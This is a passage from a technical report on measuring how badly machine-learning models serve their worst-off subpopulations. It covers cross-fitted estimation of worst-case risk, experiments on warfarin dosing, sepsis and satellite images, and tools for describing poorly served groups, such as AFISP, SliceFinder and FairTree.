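Medical studies often report the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

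The AUROC is computed over pairs of patients, so there is no individual loss to average. The method for finding W_α can't be used with it, because that method sorts cases by conditional risk, highest first, and conditional risk is an average of individual losses.

Sudjianto and Liu illustrate the difference with six patients. In the first group, two ill patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and a healthy one has 0.4. In the second, an ill patient has 0.6, and two healthy ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The model correctly ranks eight of the nine pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, for an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC is 1.0 within the first group and 0.5 within the second, an average of 0.75. The average differs from the overall figure because it leaves out the five pairs that combine patients from different groups.

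Leaving out those mixed pairs can also hide a problem. Suppose one group has an ill patient with a score of 0.9 and a healthy one with 0.7, while another has an ill patient with 0.5 and a healthy one with 0.3. The AUROC within each group is perfect. But if a hospital has room for two patients and admits those with the highest scores, it will take the healthy patient from the first group and turn away the ill one from the second. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns against comparing AUROC between groups for this reason. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a measure called xAUC, which compares ill patients in one group with healthy patients in another.

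Small groups also make AUROC harder to use, because it is undefined for a group with no ill patients or no healthy ones. Even when a group has a few of each, random resampling to estimate the uncertainty may leave one kind out. The testing software *meval* (2025) reduces this problem by resampling ill and healthy patients separately.

AUROC cannot be calculated for a single patient, so AFISP chooses the worst subset by expected loss and then calculates the AUROC on it. The AUROC fell from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the worst 5%. This drop is a useful warning, but some other 5% might have an even lower AUROC, because the patients with the highest expected loss are not necessarily the ones the model ranks worst.

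### Making and recording the choices

A developer who tries several attributes or measures and reports only the most flattering results can make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares choosing attributes in this way to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until they get the result they want. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) studied models that predict public health insurance coverage and found that changing only how a model was evaluated could greatly change its fairness scores.

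An evaluator can guard against this by settling the main choices before seeing any results:

1. Decide which mistakes would do the most harm in practice, and choose a loss that measures them for each case. Report any ranking measure separately.
2. List the attributes that might affect those mistakes, including ones that the model doesn't use. Leave out the outcome unless there is a specific reason to include it, and decide whether any attributes should stay fixed.
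3. Set the minimum size from the smallest group that needs protection, using its share of the test data. If that leaves too few cases, collect more data or state that the test does not cover the group.
4. Calculate W_α at that size and at a range of others. Repeat this with a narrower and a wider Z, and compare the model with an existing method on the same cases.

The evaluator should record how each attribute was measured, how often it was missing, and which attributes were considered but left out. The record should also give the exact loss and its scale, what counted as one case, the reason for the minimum size, and the number of cases and relevant outcomes behind each estimate. If the evaluator makes or changes any choice after the results are known, the record should give the date and reason and keep the earlier results.

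## Estimating the worst case from test data

W_α is an average of conditional risks, but test data contain only the losses on individual examples. If a model misdiagnoses a 62-year-old woman with diabetes, the evaluator learns that the model was wrong about her, but not whether it is wrong about 10% or 50% of similar patients. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the risk for each kind of patient before looking for the worst ones, and errors in those estimates carry over into the search.

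Taking the highest observed losses would give the joint worst case instead, which for yes-or-no errors adds no information beyond the average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a third measure, which takes the worst outcomes for each kind of case and then averages over all kinds. This measure would distinguish the two drug-dosing models described earlier, one always off by 2 milligrams and the other off by 20 in rare cases. But it requires the whole distribution of losses for each kind of patient, which is even harder to estimate than the average.

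Researchers who study the effects of policies have a similar problem. Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk* that a policy can help people on average and still hurt some of them. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the policy, so they can't identify the 10% it hurts most. Kallus uses data recorded about people beforehand to calculate upper and lower limits on the average effect in that 10%. For a hypothetical change to job-search counseling in France, Kallus found a small overall benefit but harm to a substantial part of the population.

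### The procedure

The method of Li and colleagues needs test cases that the developer did not use in training, each with its core attributes, Z, and its loss. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Split the n cases at random into K equal parts, called folds. Five is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts a case's loss from Z. Its prediction, μ̂(Z), is the estimated conditional risk.
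3. On those same folds, find the threshold, q̂, that separates the highest α share of predicted risks from the rest.
4. Predict the risk of every case in the fold set aside, and use the dual formula to average the highest α share of these predictions.
5. Add a correction. For each case in that fold with a predicted risk of at least q̂, subtract the predicted risk from the observed loss. Add up the differences and divide by α times the number of cases in the fold.
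6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other folds set aside, and average the K results.
7. Calculate a confidence interval.

The regression can be any machine-learning method that minimizes squared error. For patients with the same attributes, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average loss, so with enough data the regression estimates their error rate from individual right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Step 3 needs only the attributes, so a hospital could also use records of patients whose outcomes it doesn't know.

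The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ̂/√n. Here σ̂² is the average over the folds of

Var[(μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊] / α² + Var[correction for one case]

The first part reflects chance in which patients the sample includes, and the second reflects chance in whether the model was right about them.

Suppose a model's true error rate is spread evenly across patients from 0% to 40%. The average is 20%, and the worst quarter of patients have rates from 30% to 40%, so W_α at 25% is 35%. With 10,000 test cases, the interval would extend about 1.9 points on either side of the estimate. Almost all of that width comes from the second part of the formula.

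### What the correction repairs

Regressions often pull extreme predictions toward the average, especially when data are scarce. Suppose the regression in this example moves every patient's predicted error rate a fifth of the way toward 20%. A patient with a true rate of 40% then gets a prediction of 36%, and the average prediction for the worst quarter is 32% instead of 35%. But the model will be wrong about roughly 35% of these patients in the fold set aside, so the correction adds the missing 3 points.

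If exactly a share α of the cases have predictions above the threshold, the predictions cancel out of the sum. The corrected estimate is then the average observed loss of those cases, which the regression picked as the worst subpopulation.

The regression can still pick the wrong patients, but most of these mistakes involve patients near the threshold, where swapping one for another has little effect on the average true rate. If every prediction in the example is 2 percentage points too high or too low at random, the selected patients have an average true rate of 34.8% instead of 35%. If the errors are 1 point, the average is 34.95%, so halving the prediction errors cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

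Apart from chance, a poor regression can only make the model look safer than it is, because no quarter of the patients can have a higher average risk than the worst quarter. In an earlier example, a model had an error rate of 60% for 1% of people and 10% for everyone else. A regression that failed to detect this group, and so picked people at random, would estimate the worst-case error rate at about 10.5% for a minimum size of 1%, when the true figure is 60%.

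Results for known groups provide a partial check on the estimate. If Black women make up 6% of the data, and Z includes race and gender, W_α at 5% cannot be lower than their true average loss. If the model's error rate on them is 25% but the estimate of W_α is 18%, then unless chance explains the gap, the regression has missed a group that an ordinary table would have shown. The evaluator should then try another regression before trusting the estimate.

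### Why the regression needs fresh cases

A flexible regression can memorize the cases it learned from. Suppose a model has the same 10% risk of error on every patient and is wrong about 100 of 1,000 test cases. A regression that memorized these cases would predict a risk of 100% for the 100 mistakes and zero for the rest. If the evaluator scored the regression on the same cases, the estimate of W_α at 10% would be 100%, and the correction would be zero because the predictions match the losses exactly.

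On new cases, the regression's picks would be unrelated to the model's mistakes. The model would be wrong about roughly 10% of the cases picked, and the correction would lower the estimate to about that figure. This is why the steps above fit the regression on one set of cases and score it on another. Rotating the folds, known as cross-fitting, lets every case be used for both without contributing to its own prediction.

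Cross-fitting is common in research on treatment effects, where a second estimate also depends on the output of a first model. One main alternative, according to *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* (2025), is to rely on Donsker conditions, which are mathematical limits on how flexible the first model can be. Very flexible methods may not meet these conditions, so the paper recommends cross-fitting when the sample is large enough.

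Cross-fitting can make results less stable in small samples because each regression uses only part of the data, as *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) explains. Each regression gets half of the cases with two folds and 80% with five. Many methods also set aside some of those cases to tune their settings.

The result also depends on how the cases are randomly split into folds. *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* suggests repeating the analysis with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices), spaced at intervals fixed beforehand. An evaluator who did this for W_α could average the results and report how much they varied. Fixing the seeds in advance also prevents a developer from trying many splits and publishing the most flattering result.

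### How accurate the estimate is

Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average, so four times as many cases halve the error. The confidence interval also contains the true W_α as often as its stated confidence level implies.

The regression's errors only have to shrink faster than n^(−1/3), because their effect on the corrected estimate depends roughly on their square. The square of n^(−1/3) is n^(−2/3), which shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. With a million cases, n^(−1/3) is 0.01, its square is 0.0001, and 1/√n is 0.001.

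But this condition applies to the regression's largest error at any value of Z, so accuracy for most patients is not enough. With dozens of attributes, few datasets are large enough to make the required accuracy plausible unless the risk follows a simple pattern. The losses must also have finite variance, and the threshold estimate must be about as accurate as the regression.

Risks must also vary smoothly near the threshold, which rules out many cases being tied there. Ties are common when all the attributes are categorical. In the earlier example of document summaries, half of the cases had an error rate of 25% and half had 5%, and W_α at 80% was 17.5%. Suppose every prediction is one point too low. The average before the correction is then 16.5%, so the correction should add one point. But every case meets the threshold, so the procedure adds 1/0.8, or 1.25 points.

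Subbaswamy and colleagues, who developed a similar estimator for their work on sepsis, break such ties by adding a little random noise to the predictions. In the summaries example, this would include only about three fifths of the low-error cases, as the definition requires. Taken literally, the smoothness condition also rules out decision-tree models such as XGBoost, because they can produce only a limited number of different predictions. This probably matters little when there are many trees and few cases share a prediction.

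For samples of a fixed size, Li and colleagues give limits on the error. One of these applies even when Z is an image or a piece of text and the regression is a large neural network. For each fold, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the error is at most

(2/α) × [√(excess prediction error) + misfit + C × B × (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4)]

The excess prediction error is the regression's mean squared error on the fold minus that of the best regression of the same type. The misfit is the distance between that best regression and the true conditional risk. B is the largest possible loss, and C is an unspecified constant.

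Li and colleagues call this limit dimension-free because it does not include the number of attributes. Extra attributes matter only if they make the losses harder to predict. The drawback is that the last term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. Li and colleagues also prove a limit that shrinks faster for simple types of regression, and one for losses with no maximum, if extreme values are rare and the regression's class contains the true risk.

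The limit is too loose to use as a margin of error. If the excess prediction error is 0.0001, the regression is typically off by one percentage point. At α = 5%, the limit is then 40 × 0.01, or 40 percentage points, ignoring the other two terms. It is this large because the prediction errors could all be in the worst places. An average error of one point could consist of a 20-point error on the worst 5% of patients and none on anyone else.

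This is why the limit grows in proportion to 1/α. Ordinary sampling error grows more slowly, roughly as 1/√α, and the confidence interval accounts only for this error, not for the risk that the regression has missed a small group. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this risk is greater for small subpopulations because regressions tend to smooth over rare regions of high loss.

Li and colleagues estimate the robustness certificate, α*, by searching for the subpopulation size at which W_α crosses the acceptable loss, but they use the uncorrected W_α, which can make the estimate too small. In the example, W_α equals 40% − 20% × α, so with an acceptable error rate of 32%, α* is 40%. If the regression pulls its predictions a fifth of the way toward the average, the uncorrected W_α is 36% − 16% × α, and the estimated α* is 25%. The evaluator would then promise acceptable performance for some subpopulations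 that don't have it. It is safer to calculate the corrected estimate for a range of sizes and find where the upper end of its confidence interval meets the acceptable loss.

### A dispute over the threshold

Li and colleagues say that the estimator used in the sepsis work is flawed. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit both the risk regression and the threshold on the other folds, then use both unchanged on the fold set aside. When the evaluator holds no attributes fixed, their estimate is

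q̂ + (1/α) × average of [(loss − q̂) if μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂, otherwise 0]

In contrast, Li and colleagues choose a new threshold on the held-out fold when averaging the predictions, and use q̂ only in the correction.

Subbaswamy and colleagues present their estimator as debiased, meaning that small errors in the intermediate estimates it relies on have almost no effect on the result. They follow an approach that Jeong and Namkoong developed in *Robust causal inference under covariate shift via worst-case subpopulation treatment effects* (2020) to find the people a treatment helps least. Namkoong also co-wrote work on the other side of the dispute.

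Li and colleagues object that this approach does not treat the threshold as a separate ingredient, which they say would require correcting for errors in the threshold as well as in the risks. They write that the proof is incorrect and that the estimator "does not appear debiased". One complaint is that the proof relies on Danskin's theorem, which concerns quantities defined by a minimum or maximum, even though the formula contains no minimization.

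The estimator seems sound even if the objection to the proof is right. If the regression is accurate, the formula above gives the same result on average as the dual formula with q̂ as its threshold. The dual formula is at its minimum at the correct threshold, so small errors in the threshold change the result very little. In the running example, the correct threshold is 30% and W_α is 35%. A threshold of 31% gives 35.05%, and one of 32% gives 35.2%. Doubling the error quadruples its effect, as expected with debiasing. The effect of errors in the predicted risks also grows only with their square, because they mainly put cases near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

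The two papers give the same formula for the estimator's variance in large samples. An evaluator with plenty of data should therefore get nearly the same answer from either method, and can easily calculate both. A large difference would suggest that the sample is too small or the threshold is unstable. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Warfarin doses

Li and colleagues tested their measure on models that predict warfarin doses. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. The data covered 4,788 patients and included their demographics, genetic markers, other medicines and illnesses. An earlier study by an international consortium had found that a simple linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complicated ones.

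Li and colleagues checked whether the simple model achieved this by neglecting unusual patients. They compared linear regression with ridge regression (a version that penalizes large coefficients), XGBoost and random forests (which average many decision trees). Z contained all of the models' inputs. The linear model's W_α closely matched that of the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%, so an evaluator would have little reason to choose a more complex model.

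However, all four models did much worse on small subpopulations. At α = 5%, or about 240 patients, the loss was as much as six times the average. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical miss was about 2.4 times as large. Li and colleagues measured doses on a square-root scale. On that scale, if an average miss were predicting 25 milligrams for a patient who needs 36, a typical miss in the worst subpopulation would be predicting 25 for a patient who needs about 55.

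The four curves are similar, which suggests that the choice of model is not the main cause of the high loss. The inputs may lack something that affects these patients' doses, or their doses may be inherently harder to predict. The models may still fail different people, since each has its own worst subpopulation. Membership in the worst 5% could also depend on any of the inputs, so the plot of loss by age and race doesn't show that either trait defines the group.

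The error bars also leave out an important source of uncertainty, the choice of patients. They show how much the results varied over 50 random seeds on the same patients. Running more seeds would narrow the bars but wouldn't show how much the results might differ in another sample of 4,788 patients.

The 2021 version of the paper, which did not yet include Li and colleagues' correction, already reported the sixfold increase. With so many attributes and so few patients, the regression could have missed some of the worst-served people or exaggerated the risk of others. The sixfold figure is good evidence of a serious problem, but only a rough estimate of its size.

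In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues found a clearer difference between models. They compared two random forests trained on the same hospital's data, one designed to stay accurate when doctors change how often they order tests and one ordinary. When each was judged on the subpopulations it served worst, the first model did better, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. The lead was statistically significant only for subpopulation sizes of 10% or less, where an overall average would reveal little.

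### Satellite images

In a second experiment, also first published in 2021, Li and colleagues tested whether W_α could predict which model would work best on future data. The models sorted satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Their developers had trained them on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. Li and colleagues calculated W_α on 11,483 other images from the same years, then measured the models' accuracy on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

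Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. DenseNet ERM was then trained in the ordinary way, while DenseNet IRM's training added a penalty meant to make it rely on patterns that hold in different settings. DPN-68 had a different network design. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, is a weighted average of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and a version of CLIP trained further on satellite images.

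The original CLIP classified only 19.3% of the validation images correctly and the retrained version 70.2%, as Li and colleagues reported in 2021. They gave the retrained version a weight of 40%, so that the mixture would be about as accurate as the other three models. The results were as follows, with cross-entropy as the loss:

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–13 | Loss, 2002–13 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
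|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, so an evaluator using average loss alone would have chosen it. CLIP WiSE-FT had by far the lowest W_α, and its lead was larger for smaller subpopulations. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate model both overall and in Africa, where every model did worst.

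The results looked worse when Z included more information. W_α was higher with all the recorded information, including coordinates and cloud cover, than with only year and region. Adding the true type of land use raised it sharply. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest W_α with each of these choices of Z.

These models are now old, and the result is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues had raised CLIP WiSE-FT's average loss on the earlier images from about 1.6 to 2.78. They did this by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more or less extreme without changing its top answer. They wanted a harder comparison, in which the average loss would give no hint of which model was more robust. Without the adjustment, an evaluator could have picked the right model from the average loss alone, because the other models' losses ranged from 2.44 to 2.78.

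The adjustment may also have lowered W_α relative to the average. Judging from the table, it seems to have made the model spread its probabilities more evenly over the 62 types. Between the earlier images and the later African ones, CLIP WiSE-FT's accuracy fell by 23 points but its loss rose by only 0.30, while DenseNet ERM's accuracy fell by 28 points and its loss rose by 2.63. More even probabilities narrow the gap in loss between easy and hard images, which W_α is supposed to measure.

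Two further comparisons show how much cross-entropy can reward hedging. Li and colleagues made two other mixtures of the same CLIP networks and paired each with an ImageNet model of similar accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–13 | Loss, 2002–13 | W_α at 10% | Accuracy, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP WiSE-27 | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
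| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

In both pairs, the model with the lower W_α was more accurate later. But a model that gave all 62 types the same probability would have a loss of log(62), or 4.13, on every image, and therefore a W_α of 4.13. That is lower than the W_α of ResNet-18 or VGG-11, although the model would be right less than 2% of the time. If the harm comes from wrong answers, the evaluator should also calculate W_α with the 0-1 error, which temperature does not affect. Li and colleagues left a thorough study of that loss for later work.

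The estimates were probably too low. According to the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues averaged two estimates without the correction, and their regression underestimated the most extreme losses. They found that the underestimation was worse for the ImageNet models, so better estimates might have widened CLIP WiSE-FT's lead.

### What such a comparison can prove

The satellite experiment shows that models with nearly the same average accuracy and loss can perform very differently on their worst subpopulations. The model with the best W_α also held up best later, but one example cannot show how often that would happen. A random choice among the four models would have had a one-in-four chance of picking the best. The two extra pairs add little evidence, because all three CLIP models are mixtures of the same two networks. The rule "choose the model based on CLIP" would also have been right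 every time.

The experiment also does not show that W_α predicted the particular failure in Africa. The later African images included many more homes than the earlier ones, and this change may explain part of the drop in accuracy. W_α can account for a new mix of the kinds of images in the test data if Z includes the relevant attributes, but not for kinds that were missing from the test data or for changes in what a given kind of building looks like.

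A stronger test would use many unrelated models and several datasets, leave each model's probabilities as its developer set them, and check whether W_α predicts later results better than average loss does. Published applications to new problems seem to be rare, apart from the clinical search tool AFISP. The evidence so far gives more support for using W_α to measure how badly a model serves part of the existing test data than for using it to predict which model will do best in future.

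## Describing the groups behind a poor result

A high W_α shows that the model serves some part of the data badly, but doesn't identify who is in it. The regression used to estimate W_α gives every test case a predicted risk, so an evaluator can list the cases in the worst subpopulation. But a list of 6,000 hospital stays doesn't help a doctor much. The doctor needs a description such as "patients with both sepsis and respiratory failure".

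Evaluators can describe the worst subpopulation, W_α, by looking for rules that separate it from everyone else. They can also search the possible rules directly, without finding W_α first. Images and text often come without a table of attributes to build rules from, so evaluators cluster similar inputs and try to work out what the members of each cluster share.

### Rules for the worst subpopulation

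AFISP, which Subbaswamy and colleagues tested on 60,998 hospital stays, starts from the worst subpopulation. The model they examined predicts which patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They trained it at one hospital and tested it at five, as often happens when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere. AFISP works as follows:

1. Estimate each patient's expected loss from the 91 attributes. Find the largest worst-case subset on which the model misses the acceptable standard, here an AUROC of 0.944. This was the worst 10% of stays. (The AUROC for all stays was 0.986.)
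2. Train a second classifier to predict, from the same attributes, who is in that subset. Subbaswamy and colleagues used SIRUS, which grows many decision trees and keeps the short rules that recur in them.
3. Treat the conditions in each rule as a candidate group. They allowed up to three conditions per rule.
4. Keep the groups whose AUROC is significantly below the standard and whose expected loss is at least 0.4 standard deviations above other patients'.

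The *AFISP Package*, the accompanying software, includes a tool for the first step.

The search produced 13 groups, nine of which combine two attributes. None covers more than about 5% of the patients. Some of them are:

| Group | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 |
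| Acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

The model ranks patients with both sepsis and acute respiratory failure much less accurately than it ranks patients with either condition. Some combinations, however, are redundant. Adding "no bronchitis" to "acute respiratory failure" leaves the AUROC unchanged, because nearly everyone with acute respiratory failure has no bronchitis.

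An analysis of single attributes would have found the patients in six of the nine combined groups, because those six lie inside a single-attribute group that is also on the list. It would not have shown how badly the model ranked some of these patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues, however, write that such an analysis would have missed all nine groups.

The published list includes "Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia" (low blood oxygen) twice, once with 310 patients and an AUROC of 0.82, and once with 1,468 patients and 0.89, so at least one of the labels or counts must be wrong. For patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.95 includes the standard of 0.944, yet the reported p-value is below 0.0001. The test may have treated 100 random resamples of the same patients as 100 independent observations, which would make even small differences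 look significant.

The rules also describe the worst subset only loosely. At a setting that caught 80% of the patients in that subset, SIRUS wrongly flagged about 14% of the other patients. Because the subset is a tenth of all patients, only about 40% of those flagged would belong to it.

AFISP first measures performance on the worst subset and then looks for a rule that describes it, so it can still give a useful warning when no short rule fits. In the earlier example of document summaries, the worst half of the cases consists of four separate combinations of race, income and document length. The first step would show the high error rate even if the second step found no good rule.

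### Searching the rules directly

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, search for rules without first finding a worst subset. Their tool, SliceFinder, looks for slices defined by conditions joined with "and". It compares each slice with everyone outside it, using a significance test and an effect size:

√2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

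An effect size of 1 means that the two average losses are one standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

SliceFinder's more thorough version is a lattice search, which starts with the broadest slices and adds one condition at a time. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, with 250 in each combination of sex and age band. A fifth of each combination came in as emergencies. The model has an error rate of 10% for everyone except women aged 60 or over, for whom it is 25% after a planned admission and 50% after an emergency. The evaluator asks for slices with an effect size of at least 0.5:

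| Slice | Patients | Error rate | Error rate elsewhere | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 20% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Aged 60 or over | 500 | 20% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Emergencies | 200 | 20% | 13.8% | 0.17 |
| Women aged 60 or over | 250 | 30% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Women, emergencies | 100 | 30% | 13.3% | 0.41 |
| Aged 60 or over, emergencies | 100 | 30% | 13.3% | 0.41 |
| Women aged 60 or over, emergencies | 50 | 50% | 13.2% | 0.86 |

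The search goes through three rounds:

1. It scores the six slices with one condition. None reaches 0.5.
2. It combines these into pairs. Women aged 60 or over reach 0.52, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the search reports them.
3. It adds a third condition to the remaining pairs, but skips any slice that lies inside one it has already reported. None of the others reaches 0.5, so the search ends.

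The search finds older women, although neither sex nor age alone reached the threshold. But it doesn't report the 50 older women who came in as emergencies, even though the model is wrong about half of them. To keep descriptions short, SliceFinder leaves out a slice if a broader version already qualifies. An evaluator looking for intersectional disadvantage should therefore repeat the search within each reported slice.

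The search in *AutoSlicer* (2022) has the same drawback. It also skips every subset of a slice that is already below the minimum size, which is harmless because adding a condition never makes a slice larger.

A group's effect size depends on the model's loss for the people it is compared with. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Its cross-entropy loss is higher for people in professional jobs (0.45) than for men (0.41), but the effect size is larger for men (0.28) than for people in professional jobs (0.18). This is because men are compared with women, whose loss is only 0.22, while people in professional jobs are compared with everyone else, whose loss is about 0.33.

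This can hide a problem that affects several groups at once. In the document example, each of the four high-error combinations has an effect size of only 0.29, because the other three are in its comparison group. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would report none of them. A search limited to two conditions would find nothing at any threshold, since the error rate in every such slice is exactly 15%.

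### Thirteen groups or 748

Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran SliceFinder on their hospital data. It reported 748 of the 34,716 possible slices with one or two conditions. Many of the 748 described nearly the same patients.

The researchers say that the 748 slices included all 13 of AFISP's groups. This is hard to reconcile with their settings, because they set SliceFinder's minimum slice size to 400 patients and two of the 13 groups have just over 300. SliceFinder's original rule against nested slices would have excluded several more groups. The two methods still identified largely the same illnesses.

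To test whether the methods could find a known group, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated data with ten yes-or-no attributes and randomly changed half of the correct answers in a group defined by two of those attributes. AFISP found the group in 43 of 50 trials and SliceFinder found it in 49. (The paper gives 83.4% and 94.6%, which are the midpoints of the confidence intervals.) The group made up a quarter of the data, and a smaller one would have been harder to find.

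The direct search is more thorough, but it takes longer and returns more groups for people to review. Its running time grew much faster than AFISP's as the number of attributes rose from 25 to 5,000. A doctor can review 13 groups in an afternoon, but probably not 748.

SliceLine is a faster tool of the same kind. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies it to the errors of language models. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts, SliceLine found a slice with an error rate of 93%. The questions in this slice shared much of their wording with the text, and the text was not unusually long and did not mention many named things. The paper presents the slice as a candidate for further testing, and notes that a rule with many conditions does not show that each condition helps explain the errors.

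### Trees and continuous attributes

SliceFinder and SliceLine need continuous attributes in bands, so a badly chosen age band can hide a problem from them too. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids this with a method from psychometrics, where researchers use it to find test questions that are unfairly hard for some groups. It has two versions, and the more powerful one works like this:

1. Sort the test cases by an attribute, such as age.
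2. Subtract the average error from each case's error, and keep a running total in that order.
3. Find where the total is furthest from zero. Divide that distance by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of cases. If the model does equally well at all ages, the result exceeds 1.358 only about 5% of the time.
4. Do this for every attribute, adjusting for the number of tests. Split the data at the most significant point and repeat the process in each part.

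In an earlier example, a cut-off at 60 hid a model's high error rate for people aged 55 to 64. The running total would fall up to age 54, rise until 64 and then fall again. Its two turning points would be exactly the right cut-offs, and both would be equally far from zero. With about 700 test cases, the expected distance is large enough to pass the 5% test.

FairTree runs this test on signed errors, which show whether predictions are too high or too low, and then on squared errors. This separates two kinds of unfairness. An essay-grading program might consistently mark non-native speakers too low, or it might grade some of them accurately and others almost at random.

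Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine on simulated essay scores. In one simulation, the grading program penalized only boys writing on one topic. FairTree identified the right attributes every time and SliceLine 49% of the time. In another, the program graded a minority of 50 out of 500 students too low, and FairTree identified the right attributes 93% of the time and SliceLine 5%. SliceLine achieved these results at a more sensitive setting than its default. At the default setting, it found nothing in any of these simulations. With only 100 essays, SliceLine at the sensitive setting also reported a problem in 94% of datasets that had none.

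The comparison favors FairTree because SliceLine received only the squared errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the program marks one group 0.25 points too low. The group's average signed error shifts by half a standard deviation, which is easy to detect, but its average squared error rises only from 0.25 to 0.31.

FairTree can also trace a poor result to the wrong attribute when two are correlated. In a simulation where boys and girls tended to choose different topics and only the topic affected the grades, it identified the right attribute 66% of the time.

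A more serious problem for this report is that a tree splits on one attribute at a time. In the document example, race, income and length each have no effect on the error rate on their own, so no first split would separate high error rates from low ones. The tree would miss the problem however much data there was. The simulation with the boys' essays was easier because boys as a whole also did worse than girls.

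### A search with a guarantee

None of these searches proves that it has found the worst rule. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) gets such a proof from general-purpose optimization software. The software treats including each possible condition in the rule as a yes-or-no choice. It calculates the highest score that a family of rules could reach, and discards the family if that score is lower than the best found so far.

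The study used the score that Kearns and colleagues proposed, which multiplies a group's gap by the group's share of the population. The data came from a 2018 census survey of California. In the largest of five tasks, 12 attributes produced about 56 million possible "and" rules. In samples of 50,000 people, the software found the top-scoring rule and proved that no other scored higher.

Groups defined by weighted scores of the attributes were harder to search. The software did not prove within its 10,000-second limit that it had found the most unfairly treated group, but the groups it found were treated more unfairly than those found by Kearns and colleagues' own algorithm. This confirms that a model can pass that algorithm's audit even though a worse-treated group exists.

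In this comparison, Němeček and colleagues searched for gaps in recorded outcomes, but an evaluator could use the same program to search for gaps in a model's errors by replacing each case's outcome with its error. The score would still favor large groups. In the hospital example, women aged 60 or over score 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, while the emergencies among them score 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175. So the program would return the same group as SliceFinder and again fail to single out the patients with the highest error rate. The proof also covers only the sample, where the top score may be partly due to luck.

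### When one rule is not enough

The worst subpopulation may not fit a single "and" rule, so even a perfect search over such rules can miss it. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study groups whose outcomes differ as much as possible from those of the whole population. They assume that the population divides into regions, and that outcomes follow the same distribution throughout each region. They prove that, for any minimum group size, some combination of whole regions plus part of at most one more is the most unusual group. The worst subpopulation in the document example may have the same structure, consisting of all four high-error combinations and a fraction of the others.

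AtomSD fits a decision tree to find the regions, then adds or removes regions to make the group more unusual. The tests compared it with four other tools on 19 datasets at five minimum group sizes. AtomSD found the most unusual group in 78 of the 95 comparisons, partly because the other tools often found no group that was large enough and so scored zero.

Yang and colleagues did not test AtomSD on model errors, though an evaluator could use the loss as the outcome. AtomSD might then also return a group that the model serves unusually well, because the tool's measure counts differences in either direction. Its descriptions are also longer, with several rules joined by "or", so a doctor may find it hard to see what the patients have in common.

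### Clusters of pictures and text

Evaluators often represent a picture or a passage of text with an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar inputs close together. A slice is then a cluster of nearby inputs with many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice more precisely as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are as coherent as possible.

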